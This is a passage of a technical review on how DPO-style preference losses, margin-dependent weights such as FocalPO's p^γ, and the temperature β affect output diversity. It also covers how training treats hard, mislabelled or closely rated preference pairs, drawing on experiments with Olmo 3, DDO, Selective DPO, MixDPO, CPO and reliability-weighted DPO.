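| Loss | β | Margin u | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
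| Detached p^γ, γ = 0.05 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Detached p^γ, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| FocalPO (not detached), γ = 0.05 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Detached (1 − p)^γ, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9998 | 0.003 |

Liu and colleagues tested their (1 − p)^γ variant at γ = 1 without detaching it, and in this example that version settles at 0.62 instead of 0.60.

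The two DPO rows have the same margin, so the preference probability is 0.70 in both, with the same entropy. Yet at β = 0.1 the model gives response B about once in 4,800 attempts. At FocalPO's γ of 0.05, the weight moves the probability of A by two percentage points, while a tenfold change in β moves it by thirty. A detached p^γ would need γ = 0.9 to match that change in β, and a detached (1 − p)^γ would need γ = 9 to undo it.

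Slocum and colleagues say that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. Within that range, there is little variety left for a small γ to remove. At β = 0.1, a detached γ of 0.05 lowers the probability of B from 0.021% to 0.013%, a difference too small to notice in 16 sampled responses.

A sharper preference can also increase variety, if it works against the reference model's bias. Suppose the reference model favours B by 9 to 1 and β is 1. DPO then gives A a probability of 21%, while a detached p^γ with γ = 0.5 gives it 38%, which raises entropy from 0.73 to 0.96 bits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that DPO's ideal model can be more or less concentrated than human responses, depending on the reward, the reference model and those responses.

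### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation needs conflicting labels on the same pair, but Chen and colleagues observe that the great majority of datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the combined label. A pair with a single label has no finite balance point under DPO, and neither weight changes this, so the weight affects only how fast the margin grows.

In practice training stops early, so its speed affects the result, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one the equivalence with β predicts. At the first step every p is one half, so p^γ and (1 − p)^γ both multiply DPO's weight by 0.5^γ and slow training equally. Consider a pair with one label, and assume that no other pair affects it and that the bracket in DPO's gradient keeps a constant size. In the time DPO takes to raise u from 0 to 2, a detached p^γ raises it to 1.66 and a detached (1 − p)^γ raises it to 1.05,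 both with γ = 1. Both leave the model closer to the reference model than DPO does, even though p^γ would sharpen a disputed preference in the long run. A higher learning rate could offset the slowdown. Dr. DPO avoids the slowdown at the start because it divides by the average factor.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* offers a way to separate these effects. It measures concentration by the chance that two responses to the same prompt are identical, and splits the gap between a trained model and a human target into two parts. The first comes from the objective and would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. The second comes from limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. In the two-response example, a detached p^γ with γ = 0.5 raises the chance of a match from 58% to 74%, and this increase comes entirely from the objective. The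 derivation does not cover the second part, which may be larger, given the gap Chen and colleagues found between real and perfectly trained models.

The two parts can also offset each other. The focal loss is minimised by confidence levels that are too low, while deep networks tend to be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that this is why the focal loss can improve the calibration of image classifiers.

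The assumption that each margin moves freely is also false, because all pairs share the model's parameters. In one respect, this sharing makes the derivation more relevant. Suppose a dataset has 100 similar prompts with one label each, and 70 labels favour a bulleted list while 30 favour a plain paragraph. If the model can't distinguish the prompts well enough to learn each label separately, it learns one common margin, and the balance point is the one derived for q = 0.7. How much real models average over similar pairs in this way is an empirical question.

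Sharing parameters also affects responses outside the pair. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" found in studies of DPO's learning dynamics. Lowering the probability of rejected responses also lowers the probability of nearly every other response, and most of the lost probability goes to the response the model was already most confident about. Meanwhile, the pair's margin can settle at a moderate value, since u compares only the two labelled responses. The same work reports that softening the downward push on rejected responses reduces the effect. A factor p^γ softens that push most on badly misranked pairs, so it might preserve some variety even as it sharpens the preference between A and B. We can't tell from the balance of gradients which effect is stronger.

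### What the weight can do that β cannot

A margin-dependent weight is useful because it changes which pairs move the shared parameters most, in a way that rescaling β can't. Under DPO, a pair with a lower margin always gets more weight than a pair with a higher one, whatever the value of β. A detached p^γ can reverse this order, while lowering β only brings the weights closer together.

Suppose 40 pairs have a margin of 2 and 60 have a margin of −5, and the two groups pull a shared parameter in opposite directions with equal strength per unit of weight.

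| Loss | Total pull of 40 pairs at u = 2 | Total pull of 60 pairs at u = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.8 | 59.6 |
| DPO, as β approaches 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Detached p^γ, γ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Detached p^γ, γ = 1 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

The middle columns of pull omit the β in front of DPO's gradient because it multiplies both groups equally. The misranked pairs have more total pull at every β, because there are more of them and each has at least as much weight. With γ = 1, the correctly ranked pairs have ten times as much total pull as the misranked ones. With FocalPO's γ of 0.05, the misranked pairs would still have more than seven times as much as the correctly ranked ones.

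Giving more weight to correctly ranked pairs could reduce diversity across prompts. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so a pair becomes misranked only when training on other pairs lowers its margin. Many misranked pairs are therefore likely to be exceptions to something the model has learned from the rest of the data. If most labels favour bulleted lists and a few prompts call for a paragraph, the model may start to write lists everywhere, and the paragraph pairs become misranked. DPO then gives those pairs more weight, which helps the model learn when to make an exception. A factor p^γ gives them less weight, so the model writes lists even where a paragraph is preferred. If the exceptions are labelling errors, however, ignoring them does no harm.

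Some evidence suggests that changing which parts of the data drive the update can achieve what no choice of β does, although this evidence comes from weighting tokens instead of pairs. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight of tokens in the rejected response whose gradients point the same way as those of preferred behaviour. Plain DPO had its best average benchmark score at a β of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. With the token weights, scores kept improving as β fell, and at β = 0.002 they exceeded DPO's best result in the sweep. These scores measure capability, not diversity, but they show that a small β does less damage when combined with such weights.

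## What experiments show about diversity after preference tuning

The balance of gradients predicts that a factor p^γ sharpens disputed preferences much as a lower β does. The experiments below examine diversity after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and methods built on DPO, but none varies a margin-dependent weight, so they test this prediction only indirectly.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, this training made the summaries that models wrote less diverse, both within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following.

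### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint after every stage. The Think lineage began with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct lineage started from that fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lineages then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the untuned base model to reinforcement learning.

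The study covers 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, most with 500 prompts. It uses four measures of diversity among the 16 responses to each prompt. One counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The main one, semantic diversity, is the average distance in meaning between responses. A third uses a classifier to detect whether responses contradict each other. The fourth, the Vendi score, converts the semantic distances into an effective number of different responses, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

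The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. DPO removed over a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity, but only about a tenth of the Think model's. The effect also varied by task. In the Instruct lineage, DPO cut semantic diversity from 0.28 to 0.08 on one set of news summaries and from 0.28 to 0.23 on stories, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.14 on GSM8K school mathematics problems.

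Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lineages mainly to their state before DPO, but the preference pairs differed too, because the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The researchers also suggest that DPO changed Think less because its gradient is proportional to the gap in implicit reward, which would be small in a model whose outputs are already narrow. But DPO's weight shrinks as that gap grows, so a small gap wouldn't explain a smaller change. Their other explanation, that Think had little diversity left to lose, doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

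### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

Some loss of diversity is harmless because it comes from a model making fewer kinds of mistakes. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated semantic diversity using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The first column of figures below, calculated from their results, shows how much of the fall in diversity between the base model and the final Instruct model remains when only correct answers count. The other columns show what happened during DPO. IFEval tests whether responses obey stated constraints, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems.

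| Task | Share of the fall that remains | Diversity of correct answers before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before and after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91% | 0.171 | 0.155 | 79, 79 |
| MATH-Algebra | 70% | 0.110 | 0.067 | 56, 51 |
| GSM8K | 65% | 0.098 | 0.137 | 73, 77 |
| MBPP | 62% | 0.098 | 0.059 | 32, 33 |
| MATH-Geometry | 60% | 0.140 | 0.082 | 26, 23 |
| HumanEval | 10% | 0.109 | 0.095 | 63, 73 |

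So on every task except HumanEval, most of the lost diversity was among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues' summary figures are broadly similar, except that they put this share at 38% for MBPP. In their detailed results, 38% is the share of the loss that came from removing wrong answers, so they may have swapped the two shares.

In the DPO columns, the diversity of correct answers fell by about 40% on both MATH tasks and MBPP. Accuracy fell or barely changed, so removing errors can't explain the drop. But on GSM8K the diversity of correct answers rose by about 40%, so DPO doesn't always reduce it.

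The HumanEval result is less certain than the others. The calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and only 18% of the base model's answers were correct. Its correct answers therefore probably come from the easier problems, where solutions may vary less.

Narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. Voting this way raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Much of that gap is because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison uses two models that both scored about 49% on MATH-Algebra. The one with twice the diversity among correct answers gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other.

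When answers can't be checked, diversity and quality are harder to separate. On the story-writing task, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the diversity and would rank first on that measure alone, but it won only about half its comparisons.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered would restore variety. They report that it didn't, but their detailed results show large increases on summarisation. On one set of news summaries, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22. But its win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%, so much of the extra variety may consist of poor summaries.

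### Models that are too diverse

Karouzos and colleagues measure lost diversity relative to the base model, whose level of diversity need not be the right one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, uses human responses as the standard. It divides the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two human responses match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too diverse.

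The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large social surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means they were more uniform than people. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity rather than an exact match, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so post-training doesn't always leave a model more uniform than people. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human responses brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 from both sides on the programming problems.

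A model's answers can be too varied or too uniform compared with people's. Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 10% give another, so two people chosen at random match 82% of the time. If a model has learned probabilities of 70% and 30% instead, two of its answers match 58% of the time, which is 0.71 times the human rate. If it has learned 97% and 3%, they match at 1.15 times the human rate. Neither error is inherent in fine-tuning. To confirm this, the study trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes on two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found both errors.

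The study also proves that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the difference can't exceed 0.1. This is a weak limit for open-ended writing, because if two people's responses match only 1% of the time, two of the model's responses could still match 11% of the time. Over a long response, the divergence can also add up to more than 1, and the limit then has no effect because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

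These experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, where the training data represent the desired distribution. Preference tuning has a different target. With a small β, DPO's ideal model can exaggerate the majority's preference, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The study still shows that a fall in diversity counts as harm only relative to some target.

### Training for several successful strategies

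*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), an offline method designed to preserve alternative ways of succeeding at a task. Each task requires a series of actions. In BabyAI the model navigates a grid and handles objects, in BabaIsAI it solves puzzles whose rules it can change, and in WebShop it buys a suitable product from a simulated shop.

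To build the data, they return to a decision partway through a successful attempt, ask a larger model for different actions, and let that model continue each attempt to the end. This gives several continuations of the same situation, each labelled a success or a failure. DPO on these data learns only to prefer successes to failures. DDO also sets a target for how to divide probability among the successes. For successful continuation j, the target is

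q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^α,

where q_ref is the reference model's distribution over the successful continuations. If the reference model favours one success over another by 4 to 1, the target ratio is 4 to 1 at α = 1, 2 to 1 at α = 0.5 and even at α = 0. The loss on a pair of successes is lowest when the tuned model reaches the target ratio. On a pair with one success and one failure, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

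The experiments measure diversity in two ways. The first is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. The second replaces the number of strategies with an effective number, which is lower when a few strategies dominate. Suppose 16 of 20 attempts succeed, using four strategies. The first measure is 0.20 regardless of how often each strategy occurs. The second is 0.20 if each occurs four times, but 0.10 if one occurs 13 times and the others once each. Changes that make no real difference, such as turning left and then right again, don't count as new strategies.

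The table gives averages over the three sets of tasks for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All the preference-tuned models started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same data.

| Training | Success rate | Distinct strategies per attempt | Effective strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DPO, sampled at temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
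| DivPO, favouring improbable successes | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

DPO slightly raised the success rate but lowered both measures of diversity. The fall is more notable because both measures divide by all attempts, so a higher success rate tends to raise them. DDO improved all three. In another BabyAI test, Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful attempt and let the model continue. DDO still succeeded 75.2% of the time and DPO 69.7%, which suggests that alternative strategies help somewhat when the first one fails.

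Ko and colleagues conclude that a higher sampling temperature restores diversity but lowers the success rate. In their figures, however, raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered success by only one point and nearly closed the diversity gap with DDO. DDO's advantage is clearer in its success rate. The WebShop diversity figures also come from only three shopping tasks with 20 attempts each, so small differences between them mean little.

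Varying β from 0.1 to 1.0 in DDO's loss hardly changed diversity and only mildly changed the success rate. DDO's formula explains this result. On a pair of successes, β multiplies both the model's margin and the target margin, so the loss is lowest at the same ratio between the two responses whatever β is. Under DPO, β changes the final ratio when raters disagree, so the DDO result doesn't show that the exact shape of a preference loss matters little for diversity.

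The sweep therefore gives little information about β in DPO, and even less about γ. It changed how steeply the loss responds to every margin, whereas p^γ gives some pairs more weight relative to others. DDO's α, which does change where the loss settles, had a visible effect. On BabyAI, distinct strategies per attempt were 0.42 at α = 1, 0.52 at α = 0.5 and 0.48 at α = 0. The two sweeps suggest that diversity depends more on where a loss settles than on how sharply it penalises deviations. This fits the derivation for p^γ, which also changes where the loss settles, but it is only an analogy because neither sweep tested p^γ.

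### Covering the space of good responses

Counting distinct words can misrepresent diversity, because a model may reword one idea 16 times or add variety by writing nonsense. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure intended to count only variety among good responses.

Three methods each generated 128 responses per prompt, which were converted to numerical representations of meaning and placed on a single two-dimensional map. The density of responses was then estimated across the map, with more weight given to responses with high rewards. The high-reward region is the fifth of the map where this weighted density is highest. A method's coverage is the share of that region where its own responses reach the density cutoff that defines the region.

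In each round of DPO, DRIFT samples a new preferred response from the current model and uses a real response that dissatisfied a user as the rejected one. Of two other iterative methods, SPIN keeps the preferred responses fixed, and iterative DPO samples both responses anew. On average over 50 prompts, models trained with DRIFT covered more of the high-reward region than models trained with either method, at both 7 and 14 billion parameters.

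Unlike a count of distinct words, coverage should rise little when a new response is poor or only rewords an existing idea, since rewordings should land in roughly the same place on the map. But the high-reward region depends on which methods contribute responses, and reducing meaning to two dimensions distorts distances. In Wang and colleagues' example, the area that only DRIFT reached contained research papers formatted in a different style, which many users wouldn't regard as a different answer.

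Coverage also depends on both diversity and quality. A method that produces fewer good responses tends to cover less of the high-reward region, even if its good responses are just as varied. After two rounds on the full set of user feedback, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 46.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with DRIFT and 35.8% with iterative DPO. DRIFT also changes the responses in each pair but keeps DPO's weight, so its coverage can't show what a different weight would do.

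### The missing experiment

The experiments in this section measure diversity without changing how a pair's weight depends on a margin. FocalPO and Margin-Adaptive DPO do change this, but their reported results include no measure of output diversity. The argument that favouring correctly ranked pairs narrows a model's outputs therefore relies on the derivation and on analogies with β and with DDO's target.

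A direct test would vary γ and β together. According to the derivation, with a detached factor p^γ, pairs with conflicting labels should converge to the same point as under plain DPO with a temperature of β(1 − γ). Four runs would be enough for a first check.

| Predicted equivalent β | Plain DPO | DPO with a detached p^γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2, γ = 0.5 |
| 0.05 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |

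If the two runs in each row end with similar diversity, and the second row has less than the first, the weight mainly acts as a change in β. If the runs in a row differ, the weight has another effect, perhaps because it suppresses exceptions or weakens the push against rejected responses. Repeating the runs with (1 − p)^γ would show whether favouring pairs the model ranks incorrectly has the opposite effect. FocalPO's γ of 0.05 would probably have too small an effect to detect.

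The experimenter should save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal win rates and equal KL divergence from the reference model, rather than those with the same number of training steps. The weight p^γ also slows training, and a model that has trained less may be more diverse for that reason alone. Matching win rates keeps poor responses from being counted as useful variety. Matching the divergence separates the effect of the weight from the effect of moving further from the reference model. Two models at the same divergence can still differ in diversity, because entropy is only one of the divergence's two terms.

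The data would need several labels per pair, or the prediction about conflicting labels wouldn't apply. One could generate these labels from a reward model with known probabilities, then repeat the runs on an ordinary dataset with one label per pair to see whether the result still holds. The experiment should measure diversity among good responses, both within and across prompts, and over several training runs. The fine-tuned Instruct version of Olmo 3 would be a suitable starting model. The Think version had lost so much diversity before DPO that even a harmful weighting of pairs might appear to have no effect.

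## Whether misranked pairs are mislabelled, too hard or informative

A pair can stay misranked during training for several reasons, which call for different weights. If the label is wrong, the pair should get little weight. If the label is right but the distinction is beyond the model's ability, training on it heavily may do harm now, although a larger model could learn from it. If the label is right and the model can learn the distinction, the pair should get more weight than pairs the model already ranks correctly. The implicit reward margin u is negative in every case, so a weight that depends only on u can't distinguish between them.

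Some pairs printed in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) show how much the causes of misranking differ. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The preferred response adds it along with a long description of the route, while the rejected response adds only the punctuation, so the label looks wrong. Another prompt asks for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012. Only the preferred response is correct, but a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to add such large numbers.

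### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty with models that haven't trained on it. They split the dataset in half at random, use DPO to tune one copy of the model on each half, and record each copy's loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's three held-out losses. A loss above 0.69 means u is negative, so a model that learned from other pairs ranks this one wrongly. Memorising the pair can't lower this loss, although it can lower the loss in ordinary training.

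Difficulty measured this way is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they recorded the step after which u stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in a similar order despite different training data and random seeds, and for each model this order correlated with held-out loss at 0.92 to 0.93. But a stable order doesn't show why a pair is hard, because a wrong label that contradicts the rest of the data should also be hard to learn in every run.

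Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs, in order of difficulty. For UltraFeedback, they kept half the data. The table gives win rates in percent. "LC" is the length-controlled rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "plain" is the uncorrected rate.

| | Mistral-7B, LC | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, LC | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
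| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The reported gain of 9–16% over DPO is in percentage points of plain win rate. With length control, the gains are 6.7 and 12.0 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They chose to keep half the data after testing on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with a reward model as judge, so the AlpacaEval gains may be slightly inflated. The benefit came mainly from leaving out hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

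Leaving out hard pairs hurt performance in mathematics. Mistral scored 40.7 on GSM8K before preference tuning, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the hard pairs involve mathematics, and that the tuned model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Some pairs that look too hard when judged by chat win rates may therefore be informative for another skill.

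Selective DPO may also reduce output diversity. Gao and colleagues report that a model trained with it assigns higher likelihoods to its own responses than a DPO-trained model assigns to its own, which they interpret as greater confidence. When sampling is at temperature 1, the average negative log-likelihood of a model's own samples estimates its entropy, so the result may reflect a narrower output distribution. Lower sampling temperatures and differences in length could also affect it.

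### Wrong labels or limited capacity

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain the harm by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and training Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped once training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label noise isn't the main cause. However, this only rules out that most of the labels are wrong. If 30 of every 100 hard pairs have wrong labels, flipping all 100 corrects 30 and spoils 70, so training should get worse, even though correcting just those 30 might help.

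The flip test also used only one model and one dataset, Argilla-7k, which has a reputation for good labels. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, where other researchers have found mislabelled examples. The second row of the table above reports a more precise test, in which a reward model chose which UltraFeedback labels to flip. Flipping them raised length-controlled win rates by less than a point, which supports Gao and colleagues to the extent that the reward model can recognise errors.

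Their evidence for limited capacity comes from three sizes of Qwen2.5, trained on Argilla-7k from the easiest pairs to the hardest. They ran each size ten times, fitted a curve to win rate against the share of data used, and took its peak as the best share. This was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Difficulty also depended partly on the model, because a 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from a difficulty ranking made by a 3-billion one than from its own.

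If this trend holds, hard pairs harm larger models less, so a weight that suppresses misranked pairs should be weaker for them. A straight line through the three points, with model size on a logarithmic scale, would put the best share at 100% at about 70 billion parameters. That extrapolation is fragile, and if some labels are wrong, the best share should level off below 100%. The experiment did not test larger models, other model families or other datasets. Larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better, which would raise the best share even if no hard pair became learnable. A direct test would check whether the 14-billion-parameter model correctly ranks held-out pairs that the 3-billion-parameter model gets wrong.

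### Pairs with close ratings

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, object to discarding difficult pairs, but they define difficulty differently. They call a pair difficult when other language models gave its two responses similar ratings. Training on such pairs with DPO can lower the probability of both responses. They suggest this happens because the two responses are so similar that the gradient becomes unstable.

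Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, ignoring the rejected ones. The win rates below come from a different judge, GPT-4.1, and aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| | Llama-3-8B, LC | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, LC | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
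|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

MixDPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, but on Arena-Hard it trails DPO by almost four points with Llama and barely differs with Mistral. It is also sensitive to the threshold. On Llama, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut the rate to 3.8%, about what it was before tuning. Imitation therefore helped only when Pang and colleagues limited it to a small part of the data.

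The table also weakens the case for Selective DPO. Its large advantage over DPO on Llama disappears when win rates are controlled for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Such a low win rate may be due to training settings, and Pang and colleagues were testing a rival method.

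MixDPO is consistent with the finding that DPO on hard pairs does harm, because it changes the training method. Pang and colleagues also found this harm, and they report that imitating the preferred responses of close pairs gave a better length-controlled win rate than discarding the pairs, with little loss in plain win rate. But imitation doesn't use the comparison between the two responses. When their ratings are nearly equal, imitating either one is reasonable, even if the label is wrong. The result therefore shows that these responses can be good examples, but not that the model learns anything from their ranking.

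A small rating gap is also different from a negative implicit reward margin, u. The rating gap depends only on the dataset and is never negative, because the higher-rated response is labelled as preferred, whereas u changes as the model trains. Suppose one pair has ratings of 8.25 and 8.0 and u = 3, while another has ratings of 9 and 4 and u = −2. MixDPO would use imitation on the first pair and DPO on the second. FocalPO would leave the first pair's weight almost unchanged and reduce the second's.

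The two measures may be only loosely related. Gao and colleagues found that the rating gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, while Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between rating gap and held-out loss. Both can be true if the average rating gap differs between difficulty levels but individual pairs vary widely. Margin-Adaptive DPO uses a third measure, the margin of a separate reward model, so its gains from pairs with a small margin don't show how to treat pairs with close ratings or a negative u.

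### When the loss is responsible

Some pairs stay in the wrong raw order even though the label is right and the model could learn it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* explains this by comparing DPO with a margin ranking loss, which pushes two scores apart until their difference reaches a target and then stops. Let δ be the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, and δ_ref the same difference under the reference model. Then u = β(δ − δ_ref), and as β becomes large, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

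max(0, δ_ref − δ).

DPO's target is therefore the reference model's own gap, which can be negative. In the earlier example with a longer preferred response, δ_ref is −20 and training raises δ to −10, so the model has passed the target but still favours the rejected response. The DPO loss is then 0.00005 at β = 1.

The comparison with a ranking loss is less accurate at the usual values of β. At β = 0.1, the loss in this example is still 0.31, so the pair still produces a gradient. The threshold proved by Chen and colleagues implies that this gradient shrinks more before the raw order switches when β or the starting gap is larger. Progress on such pairs can therefore be slow, but it doesn't strictly stop.

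The proposed correction, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the reinforcement-learning objective that rewards a larger δ. This leads to the loss −log σ(u − m), where

m = k · (1/π_ref(y⁺|x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻|x))

and k sets the strength. Subtracting m keeps the weight higher as u grows, much as SimPO's target margin does. However, m depends on how improbable the two responses are, and not on which of them the reference model favours. For a response with a log-probability of −100, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³, so the formula needs some rescaled probability, such as a per-token average, to be usable.

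The problem could affect many pairs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, even the ideal model under penalised reinforcement learning would rank the rejected response higher in 45.5% of pairs. The reference model itself misranks almost the same share by raw log-probability, because the estimated rewards shifted the log-probability gap between responses by only 0.2 on average, while the gaps had a standard deviation of 47.

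In the main comparison, CPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 25.1% to 26.6%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.9% to 32.6%. The difference was larger when the reference model was deliberately made worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When 20% of the data was used for this, DPO reached 17.2% and CPO 27.6%, with GPT-4.1 as judge. During DPO training, many pairs improved relative to the reference model but stayed in the wrong raw order, while CPO moved most of them into the correct order.

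Both methods used the same pairs and labels in this test, so the loss must account for part of the failure. Negative targets may not fully explain it, though. A simpler correction, which removes negative targets by replacing every negative δ_ref with zero, reached only 23.9% from the ordinary reference model, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. CPO's extra margin may therefore help for some other reason.

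A weight based on u can't solve this problem, because it counts pairs as correctly ranked if DPO has improved them, even when their raw order is still wrong. The factor (1 − p)^γ would shrink the weight of these pairs further, so they need a different target.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how far to trust each label while training the model. Each pair has a reliability w between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that the probability of seeing the recorded label is

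w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p).

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With w = 0 the method treats the label as reversed. The weight that replaces DPO's 1 − p is

(2w − 1) · p(1 − p) / (w · p + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

| Reliability w | Treatment of the label | Weight at u = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trusted | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | Partly trusted | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | Ignored | 0 |
| 0 | Reversed | −0.12 |

Even a moderate fall in w therefore removes most of a misranked pair's influence.

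Training starts with ordinary DPO, because the margins are uninformative until the model has learned something. The method then alternates between updating w and the model. It divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread. Pairs keep w = 1 if the model ranks them correctly or misranks them only mildly. For the others, w falls as the misranking becomes more severe. A penalty discourages low values of w but levels off, and once w drops below a preset level, the next update sets it to exactly 0. Unlike FocalPO's factor, w leaves mildly misranked pairs at full DPO weight.

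How well any method can detect flipped labels depends on how one-sided the true preference is. Suppose 88% of raters prefer one response (a true margin of 2) and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. Luo and colleagues show that even a method that knows the true margin will be wrong 12% of the time about whether the label was flipped. Identifying every flipped label among n pairs requires margins of the order of log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. At that margin, 99.995% of raters would agree. A single label on a contested pair isn't enough to tell an error from a minority opinion.

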